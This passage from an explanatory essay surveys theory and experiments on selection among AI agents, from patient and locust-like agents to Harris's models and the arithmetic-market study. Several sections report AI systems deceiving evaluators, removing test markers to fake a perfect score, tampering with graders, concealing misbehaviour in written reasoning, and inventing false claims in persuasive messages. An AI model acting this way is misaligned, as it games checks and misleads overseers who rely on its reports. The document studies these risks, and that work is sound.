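Evolution has produced a great deal of selfishness, which seems to be evidence against this. Christiano's explanation is that animals mostly don't plan backwards from distant goals, so only those with direct urges to feed and breed did well. People also can't copy their values into their children. A foundation has a similar problem, because it has to hire new staff, and their values gradually replace its founder's. An AI that planned far ahead and could choose its successors' values would escape both limitations.

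Christiano thinks selection among agents like that would favour patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the far future may have more children to influence it. He argues that most selfish wishes concern the near term, while people's wishes for the distant future are largely altruistic. So he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

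That conclusion depends on which patient agents exist at the start, because patience would help a tyrant or a paperclip maker just as much as an altruist. Christiano admits that his impression of people's long-term values comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. That impression is even weaker evidence about AI systems, whose goals would come from training rather than from reflecting on the distant future.

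### Goals that can't wait

Waiting makes sense for an agent that values a paperclip made next century as much as one made today. Many of the things people care about can't be postponed. Someone who is ill this winter needs a doctor this winter, and an agent that values honesty would violate that value by lying to gain power, even if it were honest afterwards.

Carlsmith lists several ways good values could be a handicap. A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent wouldn't want to cause even temporarily. A good agent may also have to protect frail biological humans during the contest, a burden its rival doesn't have. If it put off looking after humans until it had won, they might not survive that long. Deferral therefore works best for goals about the distant future and helps least with protecting people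 alive during the competition.

An agent whose goal can wait must also be willing to wait. A commenter on Berglas's post suggested that a paperclip maker that strongly preferred paperclips today would lose to AIs that cared more about the future. In the simplest case, an agent should wait as long as its resources grow faster than the rate at which it discounts future results. Suppose its resources grow by 5% a year. If it values one paperclip now as much as two in a hundred years, it discounts the future by about 0.7% a year and will wait. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, it will start making paperclips at once and fall behind, so selection here removes impatience rather than the desire for paperclips.

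An agent that waits to make paperclips must also keep that goal in the meantime. Selection won't help to preserve it, because a copy that has lost the goal competes just as well until the time comes to make them. The agent must therefore spend resources on protecting the goal, and Carlsmith notes that rivals that accept value drift can save those resources.

A commenter on Christiano's post said that Christiano had taken much of this for granted. His argument depends on people building agents with stable goals before much more evolution takes place, giving those agents altruistic values, and making them competitive enough to last. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle this, but said he meant a probability above 50%, not 90%. The commenter still worried that any agents with stable goals that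 humans could build in time would be too inefficient to survive.

### Could a patient agent keep what it saved?

An agent that saves for later becomes a target, because others can seize, tax or destroy its savings. On Earth, these might be computers, money and power stations. Courts and police protect human savers from most of this, but nobody knows whether they could protect anyone once the strongest competitors were AI systems. If savings aren't safe, an agent does better to spend early, which brings back the overhead.

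Writers on the very long term hope that distance will protect savers in space. Carlsmith says people keep telling him that space warfare favours the defender, and he is surprised at how confident they are. One commenter on his talk put the chance at about 80%. Stars are so far apart that whoever reaches one first could defend it with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. But the commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy to hit, in which case defence would take far more resources.

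Destroying savings might also be easier than stealing them. The same commenter put the chance at about 40% that agents could trigger something like vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. A saver would then have to stop every vandal, even those with very few resources. Both figures are personal guesses about physics and engineering that nobody understands well.

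### When does the competition end?

A patient agent must eventually spend the resources it has saved, and when it does, it starts to fall behind rivals that are still growing. Christiano writes that, given efficient selection, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. But if they spend their influence then, people who care about the year 10,000 will overtake them. An agent that wants paperclips but always waits for a better moment to make them never makes any, so its goal survives but the world looks the same as if the agent had wanted only to grow.

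So deferral works only if the competition ends, or at least weakens enough that it is safe to use resources for other goals. A singleton could end it, but the expansion of the universe might also do so. Distant galaxies are receding from us, and only those within a few billion light-years are likely to be reachable. Two civilizations might race to settle those galaxies with self-copying probes, one wanting only to expand and the other also wanting its probes to create happy lives once the race is over. The extra instructions would add only a small amount of data to a heavy machine. If they slowed the second civilization's probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of ten billion light-years, which is less than the difference ordinary accidents would make.

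If there were endless galaxies to settle, even this tiny lag would eventually let the faster civilization surround the slower one and take almost everything beyond it. With a limited number of galaxies, settlement would finish long before the lag mattered.

This result holds only if the second civilization can copy the first one's methods. Carlsmith's hardest case is "locust-like" values, held by agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent could use up most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Over ten billion light-years, that would give it a lead of roughly a hundred million light-years. An agent with locust-like values could do this without losing anything it cared about, but one that wanted to fill galaxies with paperclips or happy people would be using up the resources it was competing for.

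Locusts would also refuse to negotiate. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and might agree to limit them. Two paperclip makers, or a paperclip maker and an altruist, could similarly agree not to burn galaxies for speed. Locusts have no reason to agree, because burning galaxies is their goal.

A patient agent could still limit its losses. Early in the race, when burning one galaxy might win it many others, it could burn galaxies as the locusts do. Near the edge of the reachable region, where few galaxies would be left to win, it could stop burning them and start using them. How much it would have left by then depends on how much speed it gains from the burning, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to know the physics.

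He admits that locusts are a slightly unfair opponent, since he can choose, from all possible goals, the one that would be hardest for good values to beat. Real competition might never produce a pure locust. But he sees a pressure in that direction, because an agent that begins to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means. He concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition from locust-like agents, though the amount of control this could involve frightens him.

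Unlike the race for the galaxies, competition between companies or armies on Earth has no obvious end, and a company that plans to become generous once it has beaten its rivals may find that new ones keep appearing. Christiano observes that organizations that value expansion for its own sake can expand aggressively, while others find it much harder to do so without compromising their values. He hopes that AI systems able to plan properly would be better than human organizations have been at keeping their values as they expand.

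## What do mathematical models of evolving AIs show?

Hendrycks made his case mostly in words, which the economist Tyler Cowen criticized in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks hadn't built one before drawing such extreme conclusions. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. He also asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces a figure like that.

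Cowen wanted any model of evolving AIs to include two things. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, so AIs will evolve to please us. The second was the principal-agent contract, in which one party pays another to act in its interest. Cowen thought such contracts might get the best possible work out of AIs that don't mind risk. AIs that dislike risk would shirk somewhat, and if they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection.

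Hendrycks used the Price equation, but Cowen wanted a different kind of model. The equation holds for any population, so it yields no predictions until someone specifies which AIs people copy and how the copies differ from their parents.

### When does selection make a population fitter?

The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term and a transmission term, and the trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so with w for fitness and a bar for an average, the equation becomes:

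Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E(w · Δw) / w̄

If copies are always exact, the last term is zero. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness rises until all the survivors are equally fit. This is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

For example, suppose half the AIs in a population leave one copy each and the other half leave two. Average fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. The fitter design makes up two thirds of the next generation, which raises average fitness to 1.67, as expected.

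Fisher's theorem covers only the spread of the best design already present. Better designs need variation, which can lower average fitness faster than selection raises it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Kenneth Harris, 2026) gives a formula for a population whose traits mutate at random around a peak of high fitness. With two traits and a peak that has a fitness of 2 but is only as wide as a typical mutation, most offspring land off the peak, and the population shrinks, multiplying by 0.76 per generation. With a flatter peak that has a fitness of 1.5 but is ten times as wide, the population grows, multiplying by 1.36 per generation. This effect is known as survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

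Harris doesn't think this biological model suits AI. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris replaces random mutation with a tree of programs that grows from a single program. Each program designs successors with fixed probabilities that depend only on how it works, and no line returns to an earlier program. The tree can be practically endless, since the number of different possible programs of up to one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

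People can't control which successors a program proposes, but they do decide which ones to run. A program's fitness is the amount of computing they give to its descendants. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m running at time t, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that it designs program n, then:

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

This is a breeder scenario, because humans control reproduction throughout. Anything that goes wrong in the model goes wrong without an AI escaping.

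A program that people reward generously may still have descendants that do poorly, so Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the total size of a program's lineage after t generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the value that Z(t)^(1/t) approaches as t grows. This is the lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation. Some lineages fluctuate too much to have such a value, and for those Harris uses upper and lower limits.

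Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but half its descendants are sterile. Program B has a fitness of 1.5, and so do all its descendants. After one generation, A's line has 2 units and B's has 1.5. But only one of A's two units can reproduce, and it again produces one fertile unit and one sterile one. After ten generations, A's line still has 2 units, while B's has 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

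A lineage exponent can fall from parent to descendant but never rise, because a program's own exponent already includes the prospects of its best descendants. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program designs one better successor and one worse one, in steps that halve every generation. A line that always takes the better branch approaches a fitness of 2. A line that takes the worse branch at the first step can approach 1 but never exceed it, even if it takes the better branch every time afterwards. Over time, selection removes every line that has ever taken a worse branch.

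### When does fitness rise?

Without further assumptions, fitness needn't rise. The tree of programs could be a single chain in which each program designs one successor slightly worse than itself. People would have nothing better to choose from, and fitness could fall to zero. Harris notes that a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards later success, which could explain why a capable AI would design worse successors.

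A mild requirement guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of designing a successor as fit as itself, for instance by proposing itself. If that chance is 10%, average growth over many generations can't stay below 10% of the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. Average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

Harris gets a much stronger result by assuming what he calls η-locking, which means that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and locked copies take over the population.

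To see why, suppose η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Even the best programs put a tenth of their offspring into locked lines, so the unlocked part of the population can multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 multiplies by 1.9. Over 100 generations, it grows by more than 200 times as much as the unlocked programs could.

The winners are therefore programs that have stopped redesigning themselves. Their goals stay fixed too, so selection here favours complete goal stability. But the assumptions give these programs a large advantage. Locking takes no resources, and a locked copy's fitness never changes, whereas a real AI system would lose users once their needs changed or a better product appeared. The theorem also concerns the very long run and doesn't give a number of generations. The highest reachable fitness depends on the first program,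 so a poor starting point could permanently rule out the best designs.

The upper limit on fitness also matters, because without one a new program could be so successful that its descendants vastly outnumbered every earlier locked line. If most of those descendants were useless, most of the population would be useless for a while, even as average fitness rose sharply. This could happen repeatedly. Harris suggests that a limit on reproductive fitness might therefore make AI evolution safer, and people could impose one by capping the computing that any program's descendants receive.

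### From fitness to usefulness

People want AIs to be useful, but fitness may be an imperfect guide to usefulness. In Harris's model, equally fit programs can differ in usefulness, but each level of fitness has an expected usefulness. He proves that the population's expected usefulness converges to the value at the highest reachable fitness if η-locking holds, reachable fitness is bounded, and expected usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness.

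That value could be bad. If the programs people reward most are slightly harmful on average, the population will converge on slight harm. The theorem guarantees only that the rest of the population contains nothing much worse.

Even this guarantee fails if harm has no limit. Suppose only one program in a million has very low fitness. If that program does a thousand times as much harm as a good program does good, it barely affects the average. If it does a billion times as much harm, it outweighs all the good programs by about a thousand to one. With unlimited harm, no share of bad programs is small enough to ignore, so convergence of fitness doesn't rule out a catastrophe. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to breed AI to be safe, because a good average doesn't prevent the worst outcomes people worry about.

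Harris also considers AIs that can deceive their evaluators. He gives each program two qualities, genuine capability and skill at deception, and adds their contributions to get its fitness. The two qualities evolve independently, so deceptive programs are no better or worse than honest ones at designing capable successors. With η-locking and a limit on fitness, selection pushes both qualities to their highest reachable values.

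For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, the population's fitness ends up near 13. A fully capable and honest program has a fitness of 10. If it and a deceptive rival with a fitness of 13 started in equal numbers, the rival would outnumber it by about 14 to 1 after ten generations. This can happen even if nobody wants deception and the programs don't intend it.

The result that selection favours deception follows fairly directly from Harris's assumptions that deception adds to fitness and takes nothing away from capability. In reality, as Boudry stresses, evaluators catch and punish some deception. If the penalties outweigh the gains, deception lowers fitness and selection works against it. *The Selfish Machine* and Harris's model are compatible on this point, but they differ over whether labs will catch enough deception for this to happen.

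Harsher penalties don't necessarily make AIs more compliant. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* includes a model in which people restrict AIs they judge, sometimes wrongly, to be serving themselves. Only a middle range of penalties favours real compliance. Weaker penalties leave self-serving behaviour worthwhile, while stronger ones can make it more worthwhile to seem compliant or evade control than to comply. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

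Harris acknowledges that his model is simple. His AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what humans do, and humans don't respond to them. A program can't change how it designs successors based on which rivals are doing well. The tree structure also rules out merging two codebases or reusing parts of an earlier system, though developers routinely do both. These omissions probably make the model too optimistic in some ways, since a program that could study its evaluators would deceive them better, and might make it too pessimistic in others, since people who noticed growing deception would change how they evaluate programs.

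### Would objective tests remove the pressure to deceive?

Harris proposes that reproduction should depend on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. Skill at misleading people would then no longer help a program spread. He acknowledges that AIs could still score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

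The proposal would probably reduce selection for flattery and persuasive excuses, because persuasion can't make a sorting algorithm faster. But automated tests can also be fooled. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the experimental system that rewrites coding agents and tests the results, produced an agent that removed the markers a test used to detect false claims of having used a tool, and so got a perfect score. An objective rule also had unintended results in a market experiment with AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, independent investigators found that the agents had spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

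A more basic problem is that many things people want from AI have no objective test. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) connect this to work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that strong rewards for one measurable activity can draw effort away from others that matter. This problem affects Cowen's contracts as well as Harris's tests. A contract that pays an AI for every bug it fixes gives it no reason to make its fixes easy for people to understand.

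Brennan and colleagues model the problem with a lineage of copies that each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation only one choice succeeds, the same one for every copy, and copies that make the other choice leave no descendants. In a test environment that rewards only the task, selection favours copies that always choose the task. If people then deploy these copies in a world that rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, the lineage dies out the first time the rule is rewarded, and it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations.

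Including conduct in the score doesn't fully solve this. If an agent gives the task and the rule fixed weights, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never want the agent to break it. The model does better with agents that learn from experience how often people reward each choice in each situation. But that experience has to include human judgments, which Harris wanted to remove. A reasonable compromise might use objective tests for whatever they can measure and human judgment for the rest, with independent checks on both. That would still leave some reward for deceiving the human judges.

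### Rewarding the AIs that help us

Harris doesn't specify how people decide which programs to support. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* comes closer to Cowen's first ingredient, because people in its model give extra support to AIs that seem to benefit them. It also adds a factor Cowen didn't mention, which is that copies of one AI share weights and data centres, so a single failure can disable them all at once, and they may need people to restore them.

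An AI in this model can use some of its resources to help people or put them all into replicating itself. Helping slows growth in normal times. But if people are more likely to restore the AIs that helped them, a lineage that devotes some of its copies to helping is more likely to recover from losses. Selection can then favour some helping, even if no AI cares about people or reasons about what they will do.

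If people offer only restoration, the share of copies that help under selection is:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, c is the fraction of resources that helping takes, and s is how often people correctly tell helpful AIs from the others. The letter r stands for 2s − 1, which is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Finally, h is the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, no copies help, and if it gives more than 1, they all do.

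With a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, selection favours help from 20% of copies if people judge perfectly and the AIs can't restore themselves at all. This share falls to about 15% if people are right 95% of the time, and to about 4% if the AIs also gain a tenth of the human ability to restore them. Once the AIs reach roughly a fifth of that ability, no copies help, however well people judge.

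People can also reward helpful AIs in normal times, with money or hardware for example. Selection favours full helpfulness if r times the reward is at least as large as the resources the AI uses to help. If helping takes 10% of an AI's resources and people judge correctly 80% of the time, the reward must be about 17% of what the AI normally earns. If they are right only 55% of the time, the reward must equal everything the AI normally earns, because so many rewards go to AIs that didn't help.

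Cowen was right that human choice belongs in the model, and that it can make selection favour AIs that serve us. But pleasing people is not enough, because they may be pleased with the wrong AIs. The model's rewards also do only part of what Cowen's contracts would do, because its AIs don't weigh up an offer and decide how hard to work. Lineages that earn more support grow faster, so the result holds whether or not AIs mind risk as people do. However, it requires copies to act independently. If every copy of an AI made the same choice, a mixture of helping and not helping would provide no insurance, and selection would generally favour always helping or never helping.

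### How much faster is evolution with foresight?

The models so far mostly concern where evolution leads. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how quickly it gets there, comparing three mechanisms after a sudden change in the environment. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed, and a population adapts only as better-adapted lineages grow. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, agents also create several variants of themselves, keep the one that an evaluator rates best, and decide how many to try.

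The setting resembles the choice between task and rule. Each individual takes one of two actions. Only one action succeeds in a given generation, and individuals that took the other leave no copies. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run takes each action as often as that action succeeds. If an action succeeds 60% of the time, 60% of copies should take it. Always taking it would give each copy its best chance but wipe out the whole lineage the first time the action failed.

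Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a population is by the growth it loses compared with this ideal. In their main example, the success rate of one action suddenly changes from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new environment, and the rest still suit the old one. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation. A variant closes a random share of it, up to half, before learning begins. Over 200,000 simulated histories, the average number of generations needed was:

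| Lost growth remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow in this model mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts out so rare. It takes about 114 generations to reach half the population, and average behaviour barely changes for most of that time. If no individual had the right behaviour at the start, Darwinian evolution would never produce it, because the model has no mutation. The other two mechanisms avoid this delay because badly adapted individuals can improve.

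In this example, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run only if learning closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation. If learning closes only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to remove 99% of the lost growth, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution.

The model of agent-directed evolution also rests on a generous assumption that every variant is an improvement, large or small, and that the evaluator always identifies the best one. Real changes to software often make it worse. The figures are therefore better evidence that inherited learning and guided search can save a great deal of time than of how much they would save in practice.

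More variants always speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. Trying five variants cuts the time to adapt from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and trying twenty cuts it only to about 3.7, because even the best variant can close only half the gap. An agent optimizing only for speed would try as many variants as its resources allowed. One that aimed to adapt using few resources would try fewer, and on a hard enough problem it wouldn't search at all.

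Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. The agents improve by its measure just as quickly as before, and extra variants still speed them up, but they move towards the wrong behaviour. Someone looking only at the evaluator's scores would not detect the error.

In this case natural selection can correct the mistake. Reproduction in the model depends on actual success, not on the evaluator's scores, so the small lineage that already behaves correctly eventually outgrows the rest. This can take a very long time if the target is only slightly wrong. Suppose the right figure is 60% and the evaluator's target is 55%. The correct lineage then has an advantage of only about half a percent per generation. If it starts as one individual in 10,000, it takes roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

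The correction also requires that a lineage with the right behaviour still exists, and that real results determine which lineages grow. Developers who keep only the highest-scoring versions would remove both conditions.

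## What happens when AI agents are put under selection?

Experiments are needed to test whether real AI agents vary, inherit and compete as mathematical models assume. Since late 2024, several groups have run such experiments on agents built from large language models. Many of these groups use the word "evolution", but they study different processes. Some select among the members of a population, some train a single model, and some let an agent rewrite its own instructions. Only selection on a population is evolution in the strict sense. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the training of one model as development and whole models and their lineages as what evolves.

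Experiments on much simpler programs go back to the early 1990s, when Tom Ray built Tierra. Its first self-copying program was 80 instructions long, but parasites evolved that had only about 45, because they had lost the code for copying. Avida, a later system, gave each program its own protected memory and let researchers repeat evolution under controlled conditions. Charles Ofria, one of its creators, once tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each new mutant separately and removing any that copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. The programs had no intelligence or goals, so this is good evidence that selection alone can produce behaviour that looks like deceiving an inspector.

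### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test so far of selection among modern AI agents. Each run began with 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. The researchers had Claude write these prompts by varying a short prompt about working for an arithmetic-answering service. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

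Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token condition, they instead paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt.

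Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote their prompts, how the market worked. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan to do well. A population could adapt only because the researchers copied some prompts and not others.

To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy condition, or write no more than 100 tokens per problem in the token condition. The first agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per problem, so the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either condition.

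A neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, with these average results:

| | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
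| Tokens per problem, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

In each market, the rewarded trait became more common. Late prompts in the accuracy condition included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Those in the token condition included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", and nine answers in ten were wrong. In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

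### Why the neutral condition matters

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% under selection, but it also rose in the neutral condition, where an agent's success made no difference to whether the researchers copied it. Selection therefore can't be assumed to explain the whole rise. Mutation bias, a tendency for changes to go in one direction, may also have contributed. When asked to vary a prompt, Claude may tend to make it more elaborate, and more elaborate prompts may lead agents to show more of their working. Removing agents at random makes the selection term in the Price equation zero on average, so the neutral condition estimates the transmission term by itself.

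The rise from 38% to 67% wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The correction raised the p-value from 0.039 to 0.117, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the ten runs don't settle whether there was a bias.

Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the markets with the neutral condition as well as with their own starting points. By this stricter standard, selection explains the high accuracy in the accuracy condition, and the low accuracy and low token use in the token condition. They can't attribute the higher token use in the accuracy condition to selection, because 443 tokens isn't significantly more than 383.

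The comparison may understate the effect of selection in the accuracy condition. Only 0.74 agents a round went bankrupt there, so the neutral populations went through more than twice as many rewritings in which a bias could build up. In the token condition, any bias towards longer working would have opposed selection. This may be why the average agent still wrote 160 tokens in the last round, and so lost 60 units.

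Selection can also improve a population when the changes are no better than chance. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents. A typical rewrite fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. But if one parent scored ten points higher than another, its offspring scored about 6.5 points higher on average (a slope of 0.65). Keeping the better agents could therefore raise scores even if the rewrites did not tend to improve them, though the paper doesn't rule out other explanations. If selection did raise scores this way, the foresight that Boudry and Friederich emphasise contributed less to good variants than the system's design suggests.

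### Correlated traits

The token condition never rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy still fell because accuracy and token use are correlated traits. They share an underlying mechanism, so selection on one also changes the other. For example, animals with long front legs tend to have long back legs, so a breeder who selected only for long front legs would probably lengthen both.

In the arithmetic market, written working linked accuracy to token use. Language models are much better at long multiplication when they write out the steps. The researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent that didn't write out the steps had to produce the answer in one go. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it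 came from the model rather than the markets.

The selection term of the Price equation shows why an unpriced trait can change. Suppose that fitness w falls by b for every extra token, and that accuracy has no effect of its own. If T is token use and A is accuracy, then:

Cov(w, A) = −b · Cov(T, A)

Agents that write more are more accurate, so the covariance on the right is positive and selection lowers accuracy. If length and accuracy were unrelated, the covariance would be zero, and charging for tokens would not change accuracy. Giving the agents a calculator might bring the covariance close to zero, because an agent could then be both brief and accurate.

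Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a correlation that researchers already understood, but others may be much harder to predict. They cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in many other ways, which few people would have guessed from the training material. A company that selected agents for speed or low prices could similarly change their honesty or caution without knowing that the traits were connected.

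The silent calculators also fit Hendrycks's definition of selfishness, because they stayed in business while giving customers useless answers. But no agent was trying to stay in business or knew that it could go bankrupt. This supports the view that selection can produce selfish behaviour without selfish motives. It doesn't show that such agents would resist correction, since anyone could have repaired them by editing a few sentences.

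### Do objective criteria make selection safe?

Harris suggested selecting AIs by objective criteria so that skill at misleading people would no longer help them spread. The token condition used such a criterion, because counting tokens takes no judgment that an agent could sway with flattery. The market still produced agents that were wrong 90% of the time.

Harris's narrower claim still holds, because this market didn't select for deceiving people. But selection on an objective criterion preserves only what the criterion measures, and it can damage anything correlated with that measure. The accuracy condition was just as objective and produced good arithmetic, so the problem was what the criterion left out.

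Charging for both errors and tokens is an obvious remedy, which Pilgrim and colleagues leave for a later experiment. As a rough estimate from their averages, with both charges at their original rates, the average agent from the end of the accuracy condition would lose about 373 units a round and the average agent from the token condition about 510, so the accurate agents would last longer. But if the charge per token rose above about 1.5 units, the silent agents would lose less. A larger reward for every answer could let both kinds survive, but wouldn't change which did better. The criterion would cover both traits and remain objective, but somebody would still have to set the right balance between the two charges.

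Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was usually wrong. The result applies better to work that people can't or don't check, such as a summary of a long document that only the AI has read. Most companies pay for computing, so they probably face some pressure to use fewer tokens.

The experiment is also far from an open ecosystem. People set the rules and controlled reproduction, and the agents never traded or communicated. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function, and Boudry could fairly call it breeding. But it is close to what Darwin called unconscious selection, because a rule about token costs produced bad arithmetic without anyone choosing it. The researchers tested only one model on one kind of task, and they had adjusted some settings in a pilot.

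### Does selection make agents cooperate?

An earlier experiment, on older models, also put populations under selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a Donor Game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice the amount given. All the agents gain if they all give generously, but each gains more by keeping its own units and accepting gifts.

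No two agents met more than once, so a donor couldn't expect its partner to return a gift and had only the partner's reputation to go by. It saw what the partner had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the survivors for the next generation. Each run lasted ten generations and used a single model, with five runs for each of three models.

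Average wealth, the measure of cooperation, rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly for GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their units in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may determine whether cooperation takes hold.

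In another version, donors could also give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, Claude populations became richer and used it in 0.06% of encounters, while Gemini populations became much poorer and used it in 14.29%. This kind of punishment helps people sustain cooperation, but it can leave AI agents worse off, depending on which model they use.

This is selection on a population, but it is weaker evidence than the arithmetic market. The instructions told agents that the best half would survive, so they could work out a good strategy without selection. There was also no neutral condition. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Mutation bias could produce this pattern. Selection probably had some effect too, since survivors were more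 generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run. These results don't show how large that effect was.

The game also had no human players, so it didn't test whether AIs would cooperate with people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different companies might cooperate to fix prices.

Selection can also favour the least cooperative agents, especially if they compete only with a few neighbours. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examined selection among newer models in a game where players pay into a common fund and may lose what they have kept if the fund misses its target. When players were compared only with others at their table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. With a 90% risk of loss, tables selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for tables chosen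 at random. In populations of about eight or more, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead when the risk was moderate or high. These winners could change if selection was weak or one of the candidates was missing, so the result is better evidence for the effect of competition size than for which model would win in practice.

### What happens when one model trains for an audience?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or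 harmful content.

Training generally made the models better at winning over their audiences, but in nine of ten combinations of model and harm, it also made the harm more common. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

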